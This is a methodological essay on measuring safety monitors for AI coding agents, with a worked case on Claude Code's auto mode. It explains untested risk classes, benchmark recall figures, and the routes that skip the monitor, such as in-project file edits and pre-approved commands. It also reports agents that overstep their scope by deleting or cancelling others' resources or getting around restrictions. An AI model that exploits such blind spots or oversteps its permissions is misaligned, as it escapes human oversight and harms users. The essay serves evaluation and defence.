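The best argument for using priors is that the company may have to act before it can run a test. Suppose it can afford human reviewers for one class, and they would catch everything the monitor misses in that class. Of every 1,000 dangerous actions in use, 200 are credential misuse, and the monitor misses about 60 of those. It misses between 0 and 150 of the 150 changes to security settings, and between 0 and 50 of the 50 purchases.

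If all misses are equally harmful, the company can rule out reviewing purchases without any prior, because that would stop at most 50 actions, while reviewing credential misuse would stop about 60. The choice between reviewing credentials and settings depends on the monitor's recall on settings, which is unknown. Reviewing settings is better only if that recall is below 60%.

For such cases Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If the company reviews credentials and the monitor misses all 150 changes to settings, the company stops 90 fewer dangerous actions than it could have. If the company reviews settings and the monitor was already catching all those changes, it stops 60 fewer. Minimax regret therefore leads to reviewing settings. A uniform prior leads to the same choice, since the expected number of missed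 changes to settings is then 75.

Now suppose a security engineer who has studied the monitor's instructions and similar products expects it to catch about 80% of changes to settings. At that rate it would miss about 30, so the company should review credentials instead. The engineer could be wrong, but the company should not ignore a well-founded opinion just because it is weaker evidence than a test.

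Winkler and colleagues argue for such informed priors in medicine. In the contrast agent example, they start from the old agent's known risk and weight it about as heavily as data from 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the new agent's risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. They assume that the new agent is probably similar to the old one, and the 0.11% limit is only as reliable as that assumption.

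They also show that a cautious bound can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. An informed prior, based on medical experts' knowledge of the test, gave 5.3%. The upper bound made the disorder look less likely because it assumed a higher rate of false alarms.

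The company could make a similar mistake if it treated zero as its best estimate of recall on settings. It would expect 150 misses and assign its reviewers to settings, even if its engineer had good reasons to expect 30. But the engineer's estimate is based on less evidence than the medical ones, which combined prior knowledge with data on 167 patients in one case and 13,000 babies in the other. The company will have no test results to correct the engineer's estimate with until it runs its first settings case.

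## Whether results on tested classes carry over to untested ones

Anyone who takes the invented company's 92.5% as a figure for all five classes relies on the transfer assumption, usually without noticing. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The monitor performs well on the three tested classes.
2. The two untested classes share the features by which the monitor recognises the tested ones.
3. The reason nobody tested those two classes has nothing to do with how hard they are to detect.
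4. The monitor will therefore perform about as well on them.

All three premises of this argument can be false. It still has some merit, because a monitor that compares each action with what the user asked for could make the same comparison for a purchase as for a deletion.

The company's own results only partly support the claim about the tested classes, because recall on credential misuse is 70%. A good score on a class may also hold only for cases like those in the test. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) merged nine collections of conversations and agent runs and sorted them into 15 categories of harm. They trained several safety classifiers on seven of the collections, then tested them on new cases from those seven and on the other two. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 for unsafe cases was 91% on the seven collections and 37% on the other two. Llama Guard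 3's fell from 90% to 66%. The other two collections probably contain a larger share of safe conversations, which lowers precision and exaggerates the fall in F1. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell less, from 89% to 81%.

### How much recall varies between classes

A classifier's recall often differs substantially between the risk classes that evaluators have tested, which wouldn't happen if risk classes shared the features it relies on.

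Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. They used GPT-4o to help extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules. For each rule, language models with little or no safety training wrote cases that break it, and a further prompt turned these into similar but acceptable cases. They tested 19 guardrails (safety classifiers placed around a model) on the resulting set of more than 100,000 cases. The table gives recall for four of the guardrails. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

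| Guardrail | Social media messaging | GDPR | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.3% | 60.2% | 82.8% | 36.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 3.4% | 60.6% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 90.2% | 77.1% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 54.6% | 90.0% |

Llama Guard 4 catches three-quarters of the cybersecurity cases and almost none of the GDPR cases. Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of the GDPR cases, so a result may not even carry over to a later version of the same product. Meta may never have meant the filter to enforce data protection law, in which case many of the misses reflect a different policy rather than a failure to recognise harm. A customer who assumed that the filter covered data protection would be equally exposed either way.

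Results also vary between narrower categories. On cases based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all the guardrails was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

However, the same experiment gives some evidence that results carry over between closely related classes. Llama Guard 4's recall was 55%, 60% and 58% on three kinds of social media platform, and 24% and 28% on two kinds of workplace policy. A company that has tested a classifier on password theft therefore has some reason to expect similar results on access key theft, but much less reason to expect them on purchases.

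*ExpGuard* (2026), a more recent test, covers harmful requests about finance, medicine and law, and reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Llama Guard 3 caught 48.3% of the financial prompts and 21.4% of the medical ones. The original Llama Guard did better on medicine, catching 30.4% of the financial prompts and 45.0% of the medical ones. These filters date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may perform more evenly across classes. But an evaluator can't look up which classes are hard in someone else's results, because that depends on the classifier and on whether it is reading prompts or responses. The original Llama Guard caught 45.0% of harmful medical prompts but only 12.1% of harmful medical responses.

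### Why a class went untested

A class that is hard to test may also be hard to detect, but a missing class can also be an easy one.

*RAIL Guard* (2026) scored the outputs of four AI models in six domains and counted low scores as failures. Content filters blocked so many of GPT-5.2's outputs in the code and customer domains that the results table has no figures for it in either. Code was the worst domain for each of the other three models, with failure rates from 14.0% to 46.1%, while the customer domain was fairly easy for them, with rates from 0.5% to 5.5%. Without those two domains, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall failure rate would have been about 5% instead of 11%. The experiment measured models rather than a classifier, but a filter that blocks outputs from the model generating a classifier's test set could distort that set in the same way.

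Ambiguity can make a class hard both to label and to detect. Mo and colleagues had three language models label each of their 32,460 cases. The models disagreed on 12,327 (38%), and human annotators settled those. An evaluator who couldn't afford annotators might drop the disputed cases, which could eliminate a class made up mostly of borderline ones. A classifier built on a language model would probably do well on the remaining cases, since those are the ones on which language models agree. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) describes a classifier that sorted text as toxic, spam, negative or benign. It did worst on "negative", the most ambiguous of the harmful categories, largely because it labelled benign texts as negative.

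A class that is missing because models refuse to produce it might instead be easier to detect than the tested classes. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors are 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the AI model refuses as one it answers. Either way, how hard a class is to elicit is related to how hard it is to detect, and the argument for transfer assumes that the two are unrelated.

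Developers can avoid refusals by using a generator with no safety training. *UniGuard* (2026) produces training data this way, but warns that the resulting agent runs may reflect the generator's biases.

How rare a category is, taken alone, is a weak guide to how hard it is to classify. *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a classifier for harmful Arabic prompts. Hate speech had the fewest cases of any category, 135 out of 2,405, but its F1 was 0.923, compared with 0.815 for harm to others, the category with the lowest score.

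The company's missing payment tool seems unrelated to how hard unauthorised purchases are to catch, and some would be easy. If the user asks the agent to fix a bug and it calls the payment tool, the call alone is enough to identify the problem. A misdirected payment, like the one in the invoice example, is much harder to spot. We can't tell from the reason for the gap which kind is more common in use.

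### Classifiers that read a written policy

The best argument that results carry over to untested classes applies to classifiers that receive a written policy each time they run. If the company adds a paragraph on purchases to its monitor's instructions, the monitor has a description of the class even though nobody has given it examples. A capable language model might be able to apply a new rule after reading it once, as a human moderator can. Anthropic makes a related claim that auto mode's defence applies whatever the threat.

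Experiments show that policy-reading classifiers generalise to some extent. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it describes deliberate physical harm. They drew up the test categories separately from the training categories, and none of the 52 narrowest test categories exactly matches a training category. The test pairs each question with one text for which the correct answer is yes and another that is harmful in a closely related way, for which the correct answer is no. For the question about physical harm, the second text describes a kidnapping.

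| Training so far | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | undefined |
| Public safety datasets | 46.0% | 90.8% |
| The same, plus generated examples of closely related harms | 95.0% | 75.9% |

Before safety training, the model never answered yes to the same questions, so a description of the class wasn't enough. After training on the public datasets, the model generalised to categories it had never seen in that form, with 46% recall.

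The 95% needs more caution. The published figures imply that at this stage the classifier also answered yes for about half of the texts where the correct answer was no. A classifier that ignored the question and answered yes for anything harmful would have had a recall of 100%. Some of the gain may therefore come from detecting harm in general rather than from applying the question. That would still be useful to a company that wants to block all harmful content, but less so to one whose policy permits some of it. Another reason for caution is that the same language models generated both these test texts and the training examples.

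Calvi and colleagues ran their final comparison on texts from different language models. The finished classifier reached an F1 of 91.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a larger OpenAI classifier that reads a policy, reached 94.1%. Both scores are high, but ten of the twelve broadest test categories loosely match a training category, so the test mostly shows that the classifiers can handle familiar kinds of harm with new names and boundaries. Calvi and colleagues also discarded cases where a second model disagreed with the label, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

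*YuFeng-XGuard* tested rules that were further from standard safety categories. It simulated moderation for an online shop and gave six models new rules at the time of use, such as a ban on items that violate intellectual property. Recall ranged from 32% for Qwen3-8B, when it answered immediately, to 91% for Qwen3-32B, when it reasoned first. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's recall rose to 86%. The YuFeng-XGuard classifier caught 84% of violations. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 64%, although it had come first in another test of unfamiliar policies.

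A second test widened or narrowed existing categories. For every model, between 35% and 50% of the cases it flagged were acceptable under the revised rules. The models' existing standards of harm still seem to have influenced what they flagged.

When a policy is long, the classifier also has to find the relevant rule before applying it. *RePolicy* (2026) trains this as a separate skill. The classifier is given a library that contains one applicable policy among unrelated policies and decoys. It first selects a policy, then receives the full text and judges the agent's actions. A monitor with a paragraph on purchases somewhere in its instructions could fail to find that paragraph or fail to apply it correctly.

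The company can reasonably expect a policy-reading monitor to catch some unauthorised purchases, but it can't tell from the instructions alone whether the monitor will catch a third of them or nine-tenths.

### Missing from training and missing from the test

A class left out of training is easy to confuse with one left out of testing. The classifiers were not trained on the online shop's rules, but the developers tested them on those rules, so their recall is known. The company's test leaves out purchases, so its monitor's recall on purchases would be unknown even if the company had trained it on thousands of purchase cases.

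A written policy helps with the training gap, because a classifier can use a description in place of examples. If the company wrote a good paragraph on purchases, the monitor might improve a great deal, but the testing gap would remain because the test set would still have no examples of purchases.

Evaluators sometimes argue that a classifier that did well on classes missing from its training will also do well on a class missing from the test. Good results on unfamiliar classes are better evidence for this than good results on familiar ones, because they show that the classifier can cope with something new. But evaluators are still inferring performance on one unfamiliar class from results on others.

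### Leaving one class out at a time

Evaluators can test the assumption that results carry over to untested classes by treating a tested class as if it were untested. In the simplest version, which requires no new experiment, they set aside the recall for one class, predict it from the average recall on the others, and compare the prediction with the measured value.

Kang and colleagues' results, which divide the eight domains into twelve groups of cases, allow this check on more classes than the company has. For Granite Guardian (3B), the average of the other eleven groups predicts recall to within nine points for every group except code generation, where the prediction is 84% and the measured recall is 55%. For Llama Guard 4, the prediction is off by at least 12 points for every group. The prediction is 44% for GDPR, where measured recall is 3.4%, and 37% for cybersecurity, where measured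 recall is 75.9%. Results on tested groups thus carry over fairly well for Granite Guardian and badly for Llama Guard 4. Even for Granite Guardian, the eleven accurate predictions would not have revealed the low recall on code generation.

This version checks the evaluator's prediction, but the classifier may have trained on every class. To learn how a classifier handles a class that is new to it, researchers have to remove the class from training as well. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) did this in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, for programs that identify which hacking group made a piece of malware. They had 3,594 samples from 12 groups. In each of 12 rounds, they removed one group from the training data, retrained, and tested on samples from all 12.

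They compared two kinds of program. A conventional classifier has to name one of the groups it knows, so it gets every sample from the left-out group wrong. Their alternative applies a yes-or-no classifier for each known group, in order of reliability, and names the first group whose classifier accepts the sample. If none does, it abstains and leaves the sample to a human analyst. In each round they retrained all the yes-or-no classifiers, because the earlier training had used the left-out group's samples as negative examples.

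| | Conventional classifier | Classifier that can abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision with all groups known | 91% | 98% |
| Mean precision with one group left out | 78% | 96% |
| Left-out samples on which it abstained | 0% | 88% |
| Samples from known groups that it attributed | 100% | 78% |

Abstaining prevented most of the false attributions to known groups, but the program also left about a fifth of the samples from known groups unattributed. When all groups were known, it made 87% fewer wrong attributions than the conventional classifier and 14% fewer correct ones.

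The 88% is an average of widely varying results. The program abstained on every sample from two of the left-out groups but on only 53% of those from the Gorgon Group, and it attributed many of the other Gorgon samples to a group called APT28. The eleven groups other than Gorgon averaged 91%, and none was below 74%, so a prediction for Gorgon based on them would have been far too high. With a less cautious threshold, the program abstained on only 45% of left-out samples on average, and its rate for the Equation Group fell from 99% to zero.

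In a larger experiment, Williams and colleagues trained the program on 12 groups and included 60 others in the test. It abstained on 94% of the samples from the unseen groups, and its precision was 92% on the samples it attributed. The 94% is pooled over samples, so the program could have misattributed every sample from a few small groups without lowering the figure much.

Abstaining may not help a monitor of agent actions as much. Every sample in the malware study was malicious, whereas most of a coding agent's actions are harmless, including many unusual ones. If the company's monitor referred every unfamiliar action to a person, it might interrupt users constantly. A monitor that can only block or allow can't abstain, and it may allow a danger it doesn't recognise.

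The company could run a similar test on exfiltration, for which it has 700 cases. To put exfiltration in the same position as purchases, it should keep the policy's paragraph on exfiltration but remove all exfiltration examples from the monitor's training and instructions. Removing the paragraph too would make the test harder than the situation with purchases. The company can't remove what the underlying language model learned about data theft in its general training, so exfiltration will still be more familiar to the monitor than a truly new danger would be.

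Such tests are better at refuting transfer than at establishing it. The Gorgon Group result shows that good results on eleven groups can be followed by a poor result on the twelfth. Even if all 12 rounds had gone well, the formula for a test without misses would still allow up to 22% of groups to fail, and that limit would hold only if the 12 groups were exchangeable with the untested ones.

That condition is hard to defend for a class on which nobody holds data. The malware study could leave out a group only if analysts had already identified it and collected at least 32 samples. Williams and colleagues point out that some groups are too new for this, or leave too few samples or too few consistent traces. Leave-one-out tests can't include such groups, and the same properties would make their malware hard to recognise.

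## A worked case: the published tests of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, like the invented company's monitor, decides whether a coding agent's next action may run. Anthropic has published several tests of auto mode, and researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich have run their own. Together, these tests show which risk classes have a published result and which have none.

### What auto mode decides

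Without auto mode, Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests and that people stop paying close attention after a while.

Auto mode makes most of these decisions automatically. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because checking each one would slow routine coding and the user can review them later through version control (software that records changes). Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands (text commands to the operating system), web requests and edits outside the project.

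The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons step by step about it before deciding. In both stages it reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and malicious text on a webpage doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about text that looks like an attempt to hijack it.

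Auto mode began as an option. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Four threats and four groups of rules

Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by cause and by kind. It calls the causes threats:

- Overeager behaviour, when the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.
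- Honest mistakes, when the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as its own.
- Prompt injection, when planted instructions redirect the agent.
- A misaligned model, when the agent pursues a goal of its own.

The kinds of action come from more than twenty default block rules, which fall into four groups. "Destroy or exfiltrate" includes mass-deleting cloud storage and sending internal data outside. "Degrade security posture" includes turning off logging. "Cross trust boundaries" includes running code from outside repositories and searching for usable passwords. "Bypass review or affect others" includes changing jobs the agent didn't create.

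Every dangerous action has a cause and a kind. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch (a separate line of work on the same code) because it thinks the branch is its own, the cause is an honest mistake and the kind is destructive. The rules sort actions into four kinds, which combine with the four causes to make 16 combinations, so a result for one cause may cover only one or two kinds of action.

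### The test sets of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The table shows the results for the quick filter alone and for both stages together, which is how auto mode runs in practice.

| Test set | Cases | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
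| Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The 10,000 ordinary actions give no information about recall on any risk class.

The 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. It also covers only Anthropic's own work, and Claude may attempt different actions for a hospital or a bank.

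If 17% means 9 misses out of 52, the 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. This interval is only illustrative, because Anthropic's figures may not be simple counts. The quick filter's 6.6%, for example, falls between 3 misses out of 52 (5.8%) and 4 out of 52 (7.7%). Anthropic may have averaged several runs or weighted the cases, but it doesn't explain the figure.

The true rate on new actions could also be higher than 17% because Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the quick filter and to choose between versions of the classifier that read more or less of the session.

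Anthropic reported results for the two sets of dangerous actions separately. Pooling them would have given a recall of 93.7%, with about 66 misses out of 1,052 actions, but 95% of those actions were exfiltration cases. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on the smaller set "the honest number".

### What has a published result

The coverage table for the March tests lists each threat and each group of rules. Anthropic may have tested a class marked "No published result" without releasing the results.

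| Class | Published cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: overeager behaviour | 52 real actions | 17% |
| Threat: honest mistakes | Possibly some of the 52 | No published result |
| Threat: prompt injection | None identified | No published result |
| Threat: misaligned model | None identified | No published result |
| Rules: destroy or exfiltrate | 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts; destruction possibly among the 52 | 5.7% for exfiltration; no published result for destruction |
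| Rules: degrade security posture | Possibly some of the 52 | No published result |
| Rules: cross trust boundaries | Possibly some of both sets | No published result |
| Rules: bypass review or affect others | Possibly some of the 52 | No published result |

"Possibly" appears so often because Anthropic doesn't break down the 52 actions by rule. Anthropic mentions deletions and infrastructure changes when describing typical misses, so the set probably includes some destructive actions. A breakdown would help only a little, because 52 actions spread over more than twenty rules average fewer than three per rule.

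The synthetic attempts are also hard to assign to a threat. They include uploading sensitive data and hiding passwords in web addresses, and many disguise what they do. An injected instruction or an overeager agent could produce such actions, but Anthropic doesn't attribute them to either.

Real use is unlikely to supply cases for the misaligned-model row soon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring inside the company found no malicious actions and no evasion of oversight. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs showed attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers, and these were aimed at finishing the user's task, so they would count as overeager behaviour.

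### Does the defence work whatever the threat?

Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of both. It adds that "the defense applies regardless of which threat produced the action".

This is largely correct about the mechanism. The classifier judges an action together with the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions. If an injected agent and an overeager agent produce the same record, the classifier receives the same input and is equally likely to block either agent's action.

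But different threats produce different actions. Let $b(a)$ be the chance that the classifier blocks action $a$ in its context, and $P(a \mid t)$ the share of that action among the dangerous actions caused by threat $t$. Recall for the threat is

$$\text{recall}_t = \sum_a P(a \mid t)\, b(a)$$

Under this mechanism, the probability of blocking a given action, $b(a)$, is the same for every threat, but the mix of actions, $P(a \mid t)$, can change completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier blocks 95% of blatant actions and 60% of plausible-looking ones. If 90% of overeager actions are blatant, recall on them is 91.5%. If an attacker makes 90% of the actions look plausible, recall falls to 63.5%.

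Auto mode's classifier could catch other kinds of dangerous action more or less often than it catches overeager ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent then overwrites the shared history of the code. An injected command to send passwords to a stranger doesn't resemble anything the user agreed to, so the classifier might catch injected actions more often than overeager ones. But a misaligned model could choose actions that resemble what the user asked for, or act through file edits that never reach the classifier.

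Anthropic's sentence therefore gives no figures for the empty rows of the table. A reader can infer recall for prompt injection from it only by making the transfer assumption, but miss rates in the March results already differ between two kinds of action (17% and 5.7%).

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose scope is unclear. It used 128 prompts, 32 for each of four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit the request was, how many items it could match, and whether those items were low-risk or high-risk.

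In one prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the cluster also has jobs with similar names that the agent must leave alone. A fixed rule determines which jobs the request covers, and an action counts as dangerous if it affects anything else.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were dangerous. Auto mode let through 115 of the dangerous actions (81%). The last column of the table leaves out edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

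| Task | Dangerous actions | Let through | Let through by the classifier itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 (93%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 (53%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 (77%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 64 of 91 (70%) |

Each task had the same number of prompts, but file deletion produced 59% of the dangerous actions and service restarts only 3%. The overall miss rate of 81% therefore mostly reflects file deletion. Excluding file deletion, the miss rate is 37 out of 58, or 64%. Service restarts were barely tested, with only four dangerous actions, so a single action changes their miss rate by 25 percentage points.

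The 81% combines two causes of failure. Of the dangerous actions, 51 (36%) were edits that skipped the classifier, and it missed 70% of the rest:

$$0.36 \times 100\% + 0.64 \times 70\% \approx 81\%$$

Even a perfect classifier would have left this system with a miss rate of 36%.

The agent edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects when it couldn't find the program it expected to use; it wasn't trying to evade the check. Ji and colleagues had put these files in the project folder, and their imitation commands were sometimes hard for the agent to find, so such edits may have been more common than in ordinary work. But many real projects contain files that control live systems, and editing one can do damage before anyone reviews the change.

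### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Anthropic's figure covers actions that employees noticed in real work. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against comparing the two rates directly.

Their test also focuses on information the classifier doesn't have. The agent can list the jobs on the cluster and see who owns them, but the classifier doesn't read that output. A command to cancel one precisely named job can therefore look routine even when the job belongs to someone else. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it because hiding the output from the classifier also hides any instructions injected into it.

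The miss rate for a particular user depends on what share of the dangerous actions in that user's work resemble those in the study. If 10% did and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be about 23%. If half did, it would be 49%.

The study also fills part of a gap in the March table, which has no separate result for the threat Anthropic calls an honest mistake. An agent that cancels a colleague's job because the job's name matches the request is close to that threat. Ji and colleagues call the problem scope escalation and don't separate mistakes from overeagerness. They didn't test prompt injection or exfiltration.

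The false positive rate also depends on which cases are tested. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions that reached it, or 32%, compared with 0.4% of Anthropic's ordinary traffic. Auto mode made little difference across whole tasks. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks without permission checks and 42 with auto mode.

The study is also narrow in that it used one model and four artificial tasks, and ran each prompt once. Several actions often came from the same prompt, so Ji and colleagues resampled whole prompts to calculate a 95% interval for the miss rate, 73.8% to 87.4%. That interval accounts for chance variation within these four tasks, but not for how results might differ on other tasks.

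The labels are also uncertain. Another language model, Claude Opus, decided which actions were dangerous. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. Three of the six disagreements were about whether an otherwise permitted action became unsafe when it was done by editing a file instead of using the proper command. Ji and colleagues calculated that reversing all six labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

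That check is too lenient, because it assumes the other 203 labels are correct. At the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of the 253 labels would be in doubt. If all 30 were safe actions that the model counted as dangerous misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain why the result is so far above 17%.

### Actions that never reach the classifier

A tester who gives dangerous actions directly to the classifier won't discover that some of them never reach it in the product. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, can reinforce the mistake because it describes a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs. The engineering post makes clear that in-project edits are exempt, and the documentation page *Choose a permission mode* states that some actions skip the classifier.

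*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a later comparison of approval systems that used Claude Code version 2.1.288, reports that file operations the program already allows inside the working folder still skip the classifier.

Some shell commands also skip the classifier. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, auto mode normally keeps a user's existing permission for a specific command, such as one that runs a project's tests. A destructive option added to that command could then run without the classifier checking it. Users can change a setting to send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this adds some delay.

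A coverage table for auto mode therefore needs to record each action's route as well as its threat and rule group. Within the "Destroy or exfiltrate" rule group, the miss rate could be low for shell commands and 100% for file edits inside the project.

The rules have also changed. In March, pushing code directly to a project's main branch was an example of an action to block. According to the current guide, auto mode allows such pushes by default within the repository the user is working in, though it still checks their content. If any of the 52 actions was such a push, it might no longer count as dangerous, and Anthropic would have to relabel the set before using it to measure the current version.

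### A thousand trials of an unknown number of commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published further tests when it announced that auto mode would become the default for several plans. In the largest, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

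Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers also approved the other 110 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed. This is strong evidence that auto mode did better than the testers on these commands, because both were tested on the same ones. However, the testers weren't working on their own code, and might have been more careful if they had been.

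The 89% is weaker evidence about dangerous commands in general, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought every participant had the same experience. If that means the study used a single command, auto mode must have judged it differently in different sessions.

Suppose the 1,053 trials came from nine commands run 117 times each, and auto mode missed one command every time. That would make 117 misses, one more than the actual 116. Nothing suggests that the study worked this way, but the totals alone don't rule out a pattern like this. If the trials used 1,053 different commands, the sampling error would be about two percentage points either way. If the result were effectively eight commands caught and one missed, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 57% to 98%.

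### Repeated attempts and distinct scenarios

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, built 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand, so it couldn't have tuned auto mode to them.

The ten repeats help if an attack works only some of the time, but not if it works every time in scenarios that nobody wrote and fails in the rest. The table compares two situations in which 2% of all possible attempts would succeed, and gives the chance that a test finds no successes in each.

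| Test | Every scenario succeeds 2% of the time | 2% of scenarios always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 72 scenarios, once each | 23% | 23% |
| 72 scenarios, ten times each | practically 0 | 23% |
| 720 scenarios, once each | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Running each scenario ten times instead of once changes nothing in the right-hand column, and neither would running it a thousand times, because repeating attacks adds no cases of honest mistakes. The formula for a test without misses puts the upper bound on the attacks' success rate at 0.4% if all 720 attempts count as independent and 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios do. Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones that Trajectory Labs wrote.

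The attacks also gave the classifier very little to block. With no permission checks, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The zero is therefore mostly due to the models, and the classifier's recall on injected actions remains almost unmeasured.

The same evaluation is more informative about OpenAI's Auto-review, because the agent it protected was more vulnerable to the attacks. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the current figure may differ.

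The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios, but only with auto mode on. This suggests that auto mode's safeguards stop some injections, though it doesn't show how much the classifier contributed and how much the probe that warns the agent did. Later in August, Willison (2026) described a security researcher's successful attack on Claude Code in auto mode, so the result doesn't hold for every attack.

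### Attacks on recorded sessions, and sessions from real use

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the test didn't depend on an agent misbehaving. The three datasets of attacks covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats.

Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Over both the shared and the unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

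The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was shown. It is harder to tell which risk classes improved, because Anthropic gives neither the number of attacks nor a separate miss rate for each dataset. The safety-related threats may include actions typical of a misaligned model, but Anthropic has published no separate result for that row of the table.

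Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how many dangerous actions the classifier missed. People may also choose auto mode for different kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap.

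## How a report should state its claims

A customer who reads the invented company's sentence, "Our monitor catches 92.5% of dangerous actions", could assume that the figure covers purchases. The company can prevent this by listing every class of danger it set out to cover, including those without results, and giving the result for each of the others.

### Scope before results

A report should state its intended scope before any results, because a company that chooses the scope afterwards can narrow it to fit the results. If the company looked at its results and then described the monitor as a defence against only exfiltration, destruction and credential misuse, its table would have no gaps, but customers would face the same risk from purchases. The company's safety policy named five risk classes before the test, so the report should take its scope from that policy.

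Official guidance supports this order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for third-party evaluators. It asks them to define in advance what they measure, because the definition limits the claims they can make afterwards, and to acknowledge what they exclude. It mainly covers automated tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards or agents, or the interpretation of results, so it applies to a safety monitor only by analogy.

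NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of similar guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the last of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reports that the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims, state their uncertainty and avoid generalising beyond a benchmark's intended scope. The guidance is voluntary.

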